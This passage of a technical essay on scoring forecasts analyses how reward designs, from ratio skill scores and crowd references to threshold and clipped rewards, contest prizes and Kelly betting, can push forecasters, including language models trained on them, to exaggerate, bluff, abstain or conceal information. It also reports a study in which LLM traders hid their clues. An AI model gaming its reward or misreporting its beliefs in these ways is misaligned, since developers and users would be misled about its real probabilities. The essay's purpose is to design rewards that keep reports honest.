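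A ratio is more likely to favor dishonest reports as a training reward than as a test score. Each rollout needs its own reward, so the ratio would be computed per question, however many questions the training set contains. Averaging these ratios over a thousand questions makes their mean more precise, but a report of 98.5% still has the highest mean.

### Repairs and what they do to the weights

The simplest fix is to subtract the market's error instead of dividing by it. The Brier difference weights every question equally, in that reporting a probability ten percentage points away from the forecaster's belief worsens the score by 0.01 on average, whether the event is a coin toss or nearly certain. The log difference is also proper, but reporting 1% when the belief is 2% worsens it about 20 times as much on average as reporting 49% when the belief is 50%.

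Developers who want a percentage can divide by a constant fixed in advance. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, make this point about weather forecasts, where the usual reference is the base rate. If the base rate comes from earlier data, the reference forecast's expected error is a constant and the skill score is proper. If the base rate is the fraction of yes outcomes in the test itself, the score is proper only in the limit of a large sample. On small tests, the score can also be undefined. With ten independent events that each have a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that none happens. The base rate and its error are then both zero, so calculating the score would require dividing by zero.

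A developer could use the market's average error in the same way, by measuring it on last year's questions and dividing this year's rewards by it. The questions would keep their relative weights, and a reward of 0.1 would mean 10% of that average error.

But no choice of reference gives every uninformed forecaster a score of zero. Meteorologists call a score equitable if all constant forecasts have the same expected score when events happen at the base rate. A strictly proper score cannot be equitable. If the base rate is 30%, a strictly proper score must give a constant forecast of 30% a higher average than a constant forecast of 50%, while an equitable score must give both the same average. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a similar conflict exists for proper scores that change smoothly with the report. Taggart and Loveday found exceptions when they dropped the smoothness condition.

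Brehmer and Gneiting describe another repair, which works on many improper scores. The scorer finds the report that would have the highest expected score under the forecaster's stated belief, and scores that instead. If Clara said 70% with the market at 60%, the scorer would replace her report with 84% before computing the ratio. She would have no reason to exaggerate, because the scorer already makes the best adjustment for her. But a score of zero would no longer mean "as good as the market". A forecaster who repeated a market price of 80% would be scored as if they had said 98.5%, and would average +0.69 if 80% was the true probability.

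The repair closest to the original skill score is to divide by q(1 − q), which is the squared error the market expects to have if its price is right. The reward becomes

((q − y)² − (p − y)²) / (q(1 − q)).

This is the Brier difference with a = 1/(q(1 − q)), so it is proper for a forecaster who can see the price. A forecaster who repeats the price scores zero. Clara scores +0.29 if her event happens and −0.54 if it doesn't. If her 70% is right, she averages +0.04.

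The weights are now far from equal:

| Market price | Weight compared with a question at 50% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 25 |

These weights do not change the best report for a forecaster who can set each probability separately, because honesty is optimal on every question. They matter for a language model because it uses the same parameters for every question and may get worse at one kind while improving at another. Dividing by q(1 − q) gives more weight in training to questions with a market price near 0 or 1. This can be justified if small risks are important, and the weights are similar to those of the log score when the price is close to the true probability.

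But the reward is also sensitive to data errors there. If a question priced at 99% should have resolved yes and the records wrongly say no, a report of 99.9% gets a reward of −1.8 instead of +0.01, and a report of 90% gets +17 instead of −1. One bad record can outweigh many good ones. The developer can limit the damage by setting a minimum for the divisor. If the minimum is 0.0475, the value at a price of 95%, no question counts more than 5.3 times as much as one priced at 50%. The reward stays proper because the divisor still depends only on the price.

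There is a further difficulty if the model cannot see the price, as in many training runs. The weight is then fixed before the outcome but unknown to the forecaster, and it may carry information about what will happen. Suppose a model's evidence leaves it unsure whether the price is 50% or 90%, with equal chances, and suppose prices are accurate. Its belief is 70%. Questions priced at 90% have a weight of 11.1, and those at 50% have a weight of 4. The best report is the weighted average,

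(11.1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5) / (11.1 + 4) = 79%.

The model would learn to report 79% for events that happen 70% of the time. The plain Brier difference avoids this problem because its multiplier is 1 whatever the hidden price is.

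## When the forecaster can influence the reference

A difference score keeps honest reports optimal as long as the forecaster cannot affect the reference forecast. Many forecasters can affect it, because a site may include their own report in the crowd average, other people may see the report and change theirs, and forecasters may choose which questions to answer and when. Training on resolved questions with stored market prices avoids part of the problem, because the model's forecasts cannot change those prices. Forecasts can still affect the reference in live contests and in training where several models forecast together.

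### Counting the report in the crowd average

Suppose Clara believes an event has an 80% chance, and the only other forecaster says 50%. The site averages the two reports and rewards Clara with her log score minus the log score of that average. If she reports p, the average is (p + 0.5)/2, so her expected reward is

0.8 ln[p / ((p + 0.5)/2)] + 0.2 ln[(1 − p) / ((1.5 − p)/2)].

Setting the derivative to zero and simplifying gives p² − 3.5p + 2 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is 0.719, so the best report is about 72%.

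| Clara's report | Her expected log score | The average's expected log score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.5919 | −0.6380 | +0.0461 |
| 71.9% | −0.5178 | −0.5842 | +0.0664 |
| 80% | −0.5004 | −0.5546 | +0.0542 |
| 90% | −0.5448 | −0.5261 | −0.0187 |

Clara's expected log score is still highest when she reports 80%, the probability she believes. But raising her report from 72% to 80% also moves the average closer to 80%. Her expected score improves by 0.017 and the average's by 0.030, so reporting her true belief lowers her expected score relative to the average by 0.013.

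The effect shrinks as the crowd grows. The best report is 78.1% if Clara has a tenth of the weight and 79.8% if she has a hundredth. In general, the odds of the best report times the odds of the resulting average equal the odds of her belief times the odds of the others' mean. When Clara barely affects the average, it is almost the same as the others' mean, so the best report is almost her belief. With the Brier difference, the best report is (π + wc)/(1 + w), where π is her belief, w is her weight and c is the others' mean. This is 70% when she has half the weight. Under both scores, a forecaster who agrees with the others has no reason to shade her report, so the reward discourages only disagreement, which is the part of a forecast that could improve the crowd's.

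Leaving Clara's report out of the average fixes this. The reference is then 50% whatever she reports, and her expected score is 0.193 if she reports 80% and 0.175 if she reports 72%. The Peer and Relative scores already leave out the forecaster's own report. In the documentation of its old points system, Metaculus describes subtracting the log score of the community average as "adding a constant", which is correct only if the average excludes the player. The formula the site used summed over all the other players.

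Honesty is still optimal if the site averages scores instead of forecasts. When it subtracts the average score of all n forecasters, including Clara, she receives (1 − 1/n) times her own score, minus terms she cannot change. GRPO's group average has the same form.

### When other forecasters respond

Excluding Clara's report from the reference does not help if other forecasters move toward it. Suppose the other forecaster sees her report and moves halfway toward it before the site computes the reference. The reference is again (p + 0.5)/2, and her best report is still 72%.

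Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, describe the same limit in a scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak that rewards each expert relative to the average of the others. The scheme encourages honesty if the experts do not revise their beliefs. A site can approximate this condition by collecting all the reports before showing any.

Prediction markets can't do this, because their purpose is to let traders learn from each other's trades. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposed a market in which anyone can replace the current probability with a new one. The trader is paid the new probability's score minus the old one's. With log scores, this is the difference between the two log probabilities, and the reference is the previous trader's probability.

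Suppose the market opens at 50%, Alice moves it to 70%, Bob moves it to 60%, and the event happens. Alice gets ln(0.7/0.5) = +0.34 and Bob gets ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.15. Together they receive 0.18, the same as one trader would have received for moving the price from 50% to 60%. The sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last probabilities, and in this market it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69.

A trader who trades only once should move the price to their belief. As *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) explains, the trader can't control the old price's score, so they face an ordinary proper scoring rule. But if Alice trades, Bob responds, and Alice trades again, the reference for her second trade depends on her first.

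Chen, Reeves and colleagues show in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* how one trader can profit by misleading another. Alice and Bob each see the result of their own coin toss, and the market is on whether both coins landed heads. The price starts at 25%. If Alice's coin landed tails, she knows the answer is no. She can honestly move the price to the bottom, or she can raise it to 50%, as she would if she had heads. If Bob has tails, he moves the price to the bottom himself. If he has heads and believes her, he moves it to the top, and Alice then profits by bringing it back down. With unlimited log scores that profit would be infinite, so the table limits prices to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

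| Bob's coin | Alice is honest | Alice bluffs, Bob trusts her | Alice bluffs, Bob is wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | +0.29 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Heads | +0.29 | +6.50 | +0.98 |
| Average | +0.29 | +3.05 | +0.29 |

Bob would soon stop trusting Alice. If on her first move she can only be honest or pretend to have heads, there is an equilibrium in which she bluffs on a third of her tails. Bob, holding heads, then raises the price only to 75%, and at that price bluffing earns Alice no more than honesty. The final price is still correct, because Alice corrects it on her last move. Until then, Bob's best estimate when he has heads is 75%, though he could have been certain if Alice had been honest.

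Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, found that whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' information is related. In one of their examples, customers predict whether a batch of products was made from good or bad materials, and each knows whether their own unit broke in the first month. Given the quality of the materials, the breakages are independent of each other. In such cases, it is an equilibrium for everyone to reveal their information at the first opportunity, and this is the only equilibrium when the number of trades is finite. In an election market where the traders are the voters, the votes are independent to begin with and jointly determine the result, so honest trading is not an equilibrium, as in the coin example.

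*The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains the difference with the economic terms substitutes and complements. The customers' observations are substitutes because each one adds less information once the others are known, so waiting reduces what a trader can earn. The two coins are complements. Bob's heads is worth much more to someone who also knows Alice's result, so Alice gains by keeping her result to herself until Bob has moved.

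One remedy is to pay less for later trades. Chen, Dimitrov and their co-authors showed that this makes the price converge to the one that reflects everyone's information. In the coin example, if Alice's second move earned half as much, she would bluff only one in fifteen times when she got tails. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, designed markets that give traders an incentive to be honest without restrictive conditions on how they influence one another's beliefs, but the sponsor's worst-case loss is larger.

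Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. Chen and Pennock describe experiments by Jain and Sami in which people traded under both information structures. When the experimenters fixed the order of trading, people manipulated the price more often with independent information, as predicted. When people chose when to trade, the difference disappeared.

Under some payment rules, even a trader who trades only once should move the market less than their belief warrants. In a dynamic parimutuel market, the people who bet on the right outcome share the pool, so later bets reduce what earlier ones earn. Chen, Reeves and colleagues considered a trader who believes an outcome has probability p above 50% and expects someone who knows the answer to bet next. If the market starts at 50%, the trader should move it only to p², or leave it at 50% if p² is lower. A trader who believes the probability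 is 80% should therefore move the market to 64%, and one who believes it is 70% should not trade.

### Choosing questions and times

Forecasters can also influence a comparison by choosing when it takes place. Metaculus, for example, gives a score of zero for skipping. Whether this rewards a useful skill depends on what the forecaster can see and how the site adds up the scores.

If Clara can see the reference forecast, she has no reason to skip. By her own estimate, her expected Brier difference is (q − π)², which is never below zero. If the reference is hidden, she may have a good reason to skip. Suppose she knows nothing about a merger and would say 50%, but she knows the crowd includes people who work in the industry. She expects their forecast to be either 90% or 10%, and to be accurate. Their expected error is 0.09 and hers is 0.25, so her expected difference from answering is −0.16,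 and no other report would do better. By skipping, she correctly signals that others know more.

If a site averages scores only over the questions a forecaster answered, she can raise her average by withholding useful forecasts. Suppose Clara expects to beat the crowd's Brier score by 0.04, 0.02 and 0.005 on three questions and to do worse by 0.01 on a fourth. If the site adds up these differences, she should answer the first three, for a total of 0.065. If it averages them over answered questions, she should answer only the first, because each further answer would lower her average from 0.04. She would then withhold two forecasts that she expects to be better than the crowd's. The site can remove this incentive by counting skipped questions as zero and dividing by all four.

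Even with the better rule, a forecaster who answers one question in ten may look excellent while knowing little about the other nine. That is acceptable for a trader who chooses which bets to make or a system that hands difficult questions to someone else, but misleading for a model that must answer every question its users ask.

If a training reward gives zero for abstaining, a model may also learn to abstain on everything. All 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo* did worse than the market on average, so a model like them could raise its average reward this way. It would then get no feedback on its probabilities. In group-relative training, if every rollout on a question abstained, all would get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from that question. A developer can avoid this by requiring an answer during training and letting the model abstain only after it has learned something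 worth reporting.

A forecaster has a similar opportunity when the reference is out of date. Suppose a contest records a price of 60 cents at noon, a new poll comes out at two, and the market moves to 80 cents. At three, a forecaster copies the new price. If 80% is right, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.04 better than the noon price's, four times the advantage Clara expected from her 70% forecast against the same price. A forecaster can gain this way by waiting and answering only the questions where the price has moved a long way.

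This copier scores zero if the price is read at the moment of submission. A forecaster who understood the poll and submitted 80% while the price was still 60 cents would keep the 0.04, which is fair because the forecast contained something the market had not yet taken into account.

Metaculus has used several rules to encourage early forecasts. Many tournament questions hide the community median at first to prevent copying. Under the tournament rules it used until March 2024, a forecaster's share of the prizes was proportional to their coverage times the exponential of their total Relative score. Coverage was the fraction of the questions' lifetime during which they had an active forecast. Halving it therefore reduced the share as much as lowering the total score by ln 2, or about 0.69. The hidden period could count for half or even all of the coverage on a question, however short it was.

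### AI systems as one another's peers

When the other forecasters are AI systems, all of these problems can occur together. The systems may read one another's reports, one company may own several of them, and they may have learned from much the same text.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three language models private clues that together determined the answer to a yes/no question, then had them trade on it in Hanson's type of market. The models took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds, and in some markets they could also post messages. Galanis chose questions for which, in theory, rational traders' information should end up in the price in every equilibrium. The median market's probability for the right answer was close to 100% for the two easiest kinds of question, 73% for the third, and 50% for the hardest, which required the most reasoning about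 what others know. Stronger models released by April 2026 did better on the first three kinds but not on the hardest.

The models often concealed information. In 99% of markets, their public messages were on average shorter than their private notes and less related to their reasoning. But they did not follow the kind of plan Alice used. They revealed their clues more often in rounds three, six and nine, even in nine-round markets, where the third and sixth rounds have no special importance. They also did not become more open on their own last turn, when honesty would not have reduced their profit. Telling them to maximize profit over all remaining rounds made no significant difference.

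This is weak evidence about models trained on trading profits, because Galanis changed only the prompts. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to bluff even if the model never plans to. If a misleading first trade happens to come before a trade that makes a large profit, training makes both more likely.

In a wagering mechanism, each participant submits a probability and a stake once, without seeing the others' reports, instead of taking turns. The payouts depend on everyone's scores. In the standard version, a participant's payout is their stake times the difference between their score and the stake-weighted average score of all participants. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that only mechanisms of this class satisfy a set of desirable conditions that includes honesty and paying out exactly what the participants put in.

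The guarantee of honesty assumes that participants would not change their beliefs on learning what others reported. Without that assumption, the stakes cause the same trouble as weights based on a hidden market price, because the multiplier on Clara's score depends on how much the others bet. Suppose Clara stakes 1 against a single opponent. She thinks it equally likely that the opponent stakes 3 on an event with a 90% chance or 1 on an event with a 50% chance. Her belief is 70%, but her score counts for 3/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so her best report is

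(0.75 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.75 + 0.5) = 74%.

With eight more opponents who always stake 1, the best report falls to 70.2%. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) defends the assumption for people because they often do "agree to disagree", but that is a doubtful basis for a contest among models that can update on any report they predict from others.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, adapted the design to language models. Their payout is

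stake × (own score − reference score − k × stake),

where k is a positive constant and the reference score depends only on the other participants. The multiplier on the model's own score is now its own stake, which it knows, so honest reports are optimal whatever it believes about the others. The best stake is the expected advantage over the reference divided by 2k. A model that expects to do worse than the others stakes nothing, which amounts to skipping the question. In the standard version, by contrast, the best stake is either zero or the maximum allowed, so it does not show how large an advantage the model expects.

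The reference score can be either the average of the other participants' scores or the score of their mean forecast. With the first version, as with the Peer score, a model with no information of its own can beat the reference by reporting the others' mean forecast whenever they disagree, and a small enough stake guarantees a profit. With the second version, repeating the mean forecast earns nothing, but a model's expected payout can rise when another participant's forecast improves.

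To test the stakes, Luo and colleagues ran several copies of one model on medical research questions and gave the relevant abstract to one copy, chosen at random for each question. With four copies, a simple average of their forecasts picked the right answer 72% of the time. Weighting the forecasts by stake raised this to 87%, about as good as a copy that always had the abstract. With four different models and no private information, the weighted forecast was right on 86.8% of questions in a general knowledge test, slightly below the best single model's 87.2%. The researchers trained only the small networks that set the stakes, not the language models. The results support the claim that a model can learn when it has an advantage, but the claim that it would report honestly rests on the proof.

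The models in that proof can share training data, biases or even all their parameters, but each must maximize its own reward, an assumption that fails when one owner controls several of them. In the earlier Peer score example, Clara expected +7.3 from her honest 70%. If the forecaster who said 40% were a second account of hers and said 1% instead, she would expect +88 on her first account. The second account would lose far more than her first gained, and the two remaining forecasters would gain as much as her first did, so the trick benefits her only if she can discard the losing account and points have value in themselves.

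Shared training also makes the crowd a weaker reference. If ten forecasters make independent, equally large errors, averaging their forecasts removes 90% of the squared error that comes from their mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only 18%. Beating a crowd of similar models may therefore be only slightly harder than beating one of them.

A model gains nothing by sharing an error with the models it is scored against. If ten models all say 80% when the true chance is 70%, each scores zero against the others, and one that corrects its forecast to 70% gains 0.01 on average. But until one of them does, the comparison does not reveal the error. A developer can detect it only by checking the forecasts against the outcomes, or by including forecasters who do not share the models' training.

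## Rewards for winning: thresholds, ranks, prizes and profit

A difference score rewards a forecaster according to the size of its margin over the reference forecast, and penalizes a negative margin. Many rewards keep only part of this, giving a fixed amount for any win, nothing for a loss, or the whole prize to whoever comes first. A forecaster can then raise its expected reward by misreporting its beliefs, even when the underlying score is proper and the forecaster cannot influence the crowd.

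### Paying for a win

Suppose a developer gives a model a reward of 1 if its forecast is closer to the outcome than the crowd's, and 0 otherwise. The crowd's forecast is 80% and the model's own estimate is 60%. If the model reports 60%, its forecast is closer only if the event doesn't happen, so by its own estimate it wins 40% of the time. If it reports 81%, its forecast is closer if the event happens, so it wins 60% of the time. The 81% report beats the crowd's Brier score by only 0.004 when it wins and falls short by 0.016 when it loses, which makes it worse than the crowd by 0.004 on average. The honest report is better than the crowd by 0.04 on average, but it earns less reward because the reward doesn't depend on the size of the difference.

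Any report above the crowd's wins with probability π, and any report below it wins with probability 1 − π. The model should therefore report a higher number than the crowd whenever it thinks the event is more likely than not, even if it thinks the crowd's number is already too high. If the crowd's forecast is 80%, reports of 81% and 100% win equally often, so the model learns only which outcome is more likely. Subtracting 1 for a loss does not help, because the same side remains the better one. Requiring a minimum margin makes things worse. If the model has to beat the crowd's squared error by at least 0.03, it must report 90% or more to win when the event happens.

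### Clipping losses at zero

A developer might instead keep the size of the gains but set every negative difference to zero, perhaps to stop one bad forecast from dominating a training step. If the model's own estimate and the crowd's forecast are both 50%, an honest report earns nothing. A report of 100% earns 0.25 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, for an average of 0.125. Without clipping, the same report would lose 0.75 if the event didn't happen, and its average would be −0.25.

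With the clipped Brier difference, a report above the crowd's has an expected reward of π((1 − q)² − (1 − p)²), which is highest at p = 1. A report below the crowd's has an expected reward of (1 − π)(q² − p²), which is highest at p = 0. The best report is therefore always either 0 or 1.

| Belief | Crowd | Best report if any win pays 1 | Best report if losses count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | anything except 50% | 0% or 100% |
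| 60% | 80% | anything above 80% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | anything above 80% | 0% |
| 95% | 80% | anything above 80% | 100% |

In the third row, the model agrees with the crowd that the event is likely, yet its best report is 0%. That report gains 0.64 one time in five, when the event doesn't happen. A report of 100% gains only 0.04 four times in five, when the event happens. Reporting 100% is better than reporting 0% only if the model's belief is above 94%.

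A developer who worries about extreme losses can, like Metaculus, limit the range of probabilities that can be reported instead of limiting the rewards. Honest reporting then stays optimal for every belief within that range.

Clipping has this effect because it makes the reward convex, meaning that it bends upward as the score rises. If the reward is a straight line, its average depends only on the average score, but if it bends upward, a forecaster also gains from spreading the score out. For example, equally likely differences of +0.2 and −0.2 average zero, but clipping turns the −0.2 into zero, so the average reward is 0.1. Where the reward bends downward, the forecaster gains from reducing the spread.

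### Contests with a single winner

A contest has the same problem as the threshold, except that the forecaster has to beat a rival instead of the crowd. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports slightly more than 90% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

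Forecasters do this in practice. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

People may care about winning even when an organiser pays them by a proper score. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who value both their score and being ahead of a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. Even a weak desire to win can be enough. Suppose Clara believes 70% and knows that her rival will say 75%. Moving just above 75% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0025 but raises her chance of finishing ahead from 30% to 70%, so she gains by exaggerating if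 winning is worth more than about 0.006 Brier points to her. Anyone who takes such forecasts at face value will think the forecasters overconfident, even if their beliefs are well calibrated. A reader who knows their motives can correct for the exaggeration.

Dishonest reports can improve a forecaster's chance of winning a contest even over many questions, although contests are often defended on the grounds that luck matters less as the number of questions grows. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the example of a forecaster who is far ahead. Suppose Clara knows that each of 100 independent events has a 70% chance, and her only rival says 50% to everything. If she reports 70%, she finishes ahead when more than 60 of the events happen, and the probability of that is about 98%. If she reports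 60%, she needs only about 55, and her chance rises to 99.9%. The less extreme reports lower her average score but also make it less variable, which protects her lead.

In one case covered by Monroe and her co-authors' theorem, a forecaster who knows that the chances are 90% should say 70% on each of 32 events. Adding more events does not remove the incentive to misreport, but it does weaken it in one sense, because a forecaster that far ahead would almost certainly win anyway. Clara's chance of winning rises by less than two percentage points, even though all 100 of her forecasts are off by ten points.

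A forecaster who is behind has the opposite incentive. She will probably lose if she reports honestly, so she gains by making her score more variable. Between these cases, two well-matched forecasters who are uncertain about each other's reports will be nearly honest, because each extra point of score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning over the range that one question can affect. This result doesn't extend easily to large contests, where even a very good forecaster has to beat the highest of many scores and so has a reason to exaggerate.

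### Lotteries as a remedy

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly optimal. A forecaster either wins or doesn't under each possible set of outcomes, so there are only finitely many patterns of winning and losing. Since there are infinitely many possible reports, some different reports must have the same pattern and therefore do equally well.

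Their solution is a lottery in which forecaster i, one of n, wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n)(i's score − average score of the others),

where all scores lie between 0 and 1. The bracket is a difference score, which they take from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. Since the chance of winning is a straight-line function of the forecaster's own score, maximising one maximises the other. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.9% if she reports 91%.

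However, winning the lottery depends only weakly on skill. No one's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. A second version runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Reporting honestly is still optimal if forecasters also believe that the events, and their rivals' reports on them, are independent from one question to the next.

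These designs solve a problem caused by having only one prize to award. A developer can reward each training attempt separately and so doesn't need to choose a winner.

### Standing out and staying close

Professional forecasters who want to win a contest or protect their reputation may report something other than their best estimate. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) found that these two incentives distort forecasts in opposite directions.

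In their model, everyone shares a public estimate of some number, such as next year's economic growth, and each forecaster also has private evidence. If the public estimate is 2% and a forecaster's equally reliable private evidence points to 4%, the honest forecast is the midpoint, 3%.

In a contest that rewards whoever is closest, a forecaster considers how many others will also be right. Most forecasts cluster around the public estimate of 2%, so a correct forecast far from 2% shares the prize with fewer rivals. The chance of being right peaks at 3% and changes slowly near there, so a forecast slightly above 3% is almost as likely to be right but already faces less competition. When a very large number of forecasters all reason this way, the equilibrium weight on private evidence is 62% instead of 50%, and the forecast is 3.24%.

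A forecaster's reputation depends on how accurate clients think her private evidence was. If they expect honesty, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that her evidence pointed to 4%. But her own best guess is that growth will be 3%, which would make evidence of 4% look inaccurate. She would rather they thought her evidence had pointed to 3%, so she forecasts 2.5%. Clients who understand this motive will stop taking forecasts at face value, so the shading cannot last as an equilibrium. Vaguer communication can survive, such as forecasting only "high" or "low". Forecasters who know they are talented may have the opposite motive and exaggerate to show their talent.

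Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of financial analysts in which high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low. This pattern fits the contest theory better than the reputation theory. But overconfidence would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that the analysts exaggerated strategically.

In the model, honest forecasts are optimal if clients commit in advance to judging forecasts only by the size of the error. A training reward computed only from the forecast and the outcome is likewise fixed in advance, so it creates no reputational reason to stay near the crowd. A grader that also judged how well informed the forecast seemed could restore that reason.

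### Metaculus's squared prize

Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score. Forecasters with negative totals get nothing. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with 30 questions and $1,000 in prizes. A forecaster who averages +40 gets $762, an equally good one who joins halfway through gets $190, and one who averages +10 gets $48.

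The square was a compromise between prizes proportional to the total, which would have spread the money very thinly, and the previous exponential rule, which sometimes gave one person more than 90% of it. When Sylvain applied the new rule to past tournaments, the winner's average share fell from 41% to 21%, and the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to 73%.

Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for a sufficiently large number of independent questions. The algebra supports this for forecasters with a comfortable positive total. Let D be the Peer score on one question and A the total on the others, and suppose that the two are independent and their sum is almost certain to be positive. The expected square is

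E[(A + D)²] = E[A²] + 2E[A]E[D] + E[D²].

The report on this question affects only the last two terms. Dividing them by 2E[A] gives

E[D] + E[D²] / (2E[A]).

The first term is the expected Peer score, which rewards honesty. The second term rewards large scores in either direction, and it shrinks as the expected total from the other questions grows. Suppose Clara believes the probability is 70% and her peers forecast 40%, 75% and 80%. Her best report is about 73% if she expects a total of +200 from the other questions, 70.6% if she expects +600 (for instance, from averaging +20 on 30 questions), and 70.1% if she expects +2,400.

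The claim fails for forecasters whose expected total is near zero or below. Suppose a forecaster's total follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 points. The average of her squared total, counting negative totals as zero, is 5,000. If she takes bigger risks that double the standard deviation without changing the mean, that average rises to 20,000. A forecaster who averages −5 per question is worse off still, because the more questions she answers honestly, the more certain her total is to be negative, so only a gamble gives her much hope of a prize.

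Independence between questions also matters. If 30 questions all depend on one election, their scores move together, so exaggerating on all of them is one large gamble rather than 30 small ones that partly cancel out. Metaculus gives less weight to questions it considers highly correlated with others in the tournament.

### Trading profit

Profit seems a natural reward for beating a market, and a simple version does better than the threshold. In this version, the model buys one contract on yes if its report is above the price and one on no if it is below. When the price is 80 cents and the model believes yes has a 60% chance, the threshold favors reporting above the crowd. A trader would instead buy no, which is less likely but costs only 20 cents. That purchase has a 40% chance of gaining 80 cents and a 60% chance of losing 20 cents, for an average profit of 20 cents.

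This reward is proper but not strictly proper. An honest forecast puts the trader on the right side of the price, but so does any other forecast on that side. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced the forecasting test Prophet Arena, gives an example with a price of 50 cents and a true chance of 60%. A forecast of 45% has an expected Brier score of 0.2625 and loses ten cents a contract on average, while a forecast of 90% has a worse expected Brier score, 0.33, but earns ten cents.

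Letting the model bet more when it disagrees more seems like a way to reward the exact probability, but it rewards exaggeration. If the model buys 2(p − q) contracts on yes, with a negative number meaning contracts on no, its profit is 2(p − q)(y − q). This equals

((q − y)² − (p − y)²) + (p − q)²,

which is the Brier difference plus the squared distance between the report and the price. The added term contains p, so it breaks the rule that kept difference scores proper. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, proved a version of this identity for every proper score. It implies that anyone who beats the market's score will profit on average from betting this way, if trading costs are small enough. But the reverse isn't true, because a forecast can be worse than the price and still profit by being far from it in the right direction.

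In Hanson's market, a trader moves the price and receives the difference in scores, and the cost of moving the price exactly cancels the added term. Polymarket and Kalshi instead match buyers with sellers, so a small bet barely moves the price and most of the added term remains.

### Kelly betting

There is one betting rule whose profit can be turned into a strictly proper reward without further adjustment. John Kelly proposed in 1956 that a gambler should choose bets to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth. Suppose there are no fees, and someone with $1 spends p dollars on yes contracts at price q and the other 1 − p dollars on no contracts at price 1 − q. The first purchase buys p/q contracts and the second buys (1 − p)/(1 − q). Since each winning contract pays $1, wealth is multiplied by

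p/q if the event happens, and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't.

In both cases the multiplier is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the market gave it. Its logarithm is ln pₒ − ln qₒ, the log difference from the market. Expected log growth is therefore highest when forecasters report the probabilities they believe, and a forecaster who copies the market's price gets no growth.

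Bettors usually describe the same strategy as a single bet. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) gives the fraction of wealth to bet on yes as (p − q)/(1 − q), with the rest kept in cash. If Clara reports 70% (p) and the price is 60 cents (q), she bets a quarter of her wealth. Her wealth is multiplied by 1.17 if the event happens and by 0.75 if it doesn't. The logarithms of these multipliers are +0.15 and −0.29, the same as her log differences in the earlier table.

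The logarithm is essential. The table shows the average rewards for someone who believes 70% when the price is 60 cents.

| Reward | Reporting 70% | Reporting 90% | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on one contract | +0.10 | +0.10 | anything above 60% |
| Profit on 2(p − q) contracts | +0.02 | +0.06 | 100% |
| Kelly betting, change in wealth | +0.042 | +0.125 | 100% |
| Kelly betting, log growth | +0.022 | −0.132 | 70% |

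Rewarding a Kelly bettor for money earned, instead of for the logarithm of its wealth, would train it to bet everything on any contract that seemed underpriced.

Metaculus's older, exponential tournament prize rewarded extreme forecasts. With natural logarithms, the exponential of a total Relative score is the product of the ratios pₒ/qₒ, where q is the median of the other forecasts. For someone who forecast every question from start to finish, this product was the final wealth of a Kelly bettor who bet at the median as the price. A forecaster with a small share of the prize pool could therefore maximise her expected winnings by reporting 0% or 100%, or as near as the site allowed, on every question where she disagreed with the median. Adding independent questions would not have removed this incentive, because the same reasoning applies to each factor in the product. The incentive weakened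 only for someone whose share was already large, since no one can win more than the whole pool.

Kelly's rule also has limits as a measure of accuracy, because it follows the log score, and a forecaster can beat the market on the Brier score while doing worse on the log score. Gu and colleagues give a three-outcome case where this happens and the Kelly bettor loses 28% of her money on average. Cautious traders therefore bet only a fraction of what Kelly recommends. Using smaller bets in a training reward would again undermine honesty, because the model could restore the full Kelly bet by exaggerating its forecast. With a quarter of the Kelly bet and a price of 60 cents, a model that believed 62% would get the best expected log growth by reporting 68%, and one that believed 70% would get it by reporting 100%.

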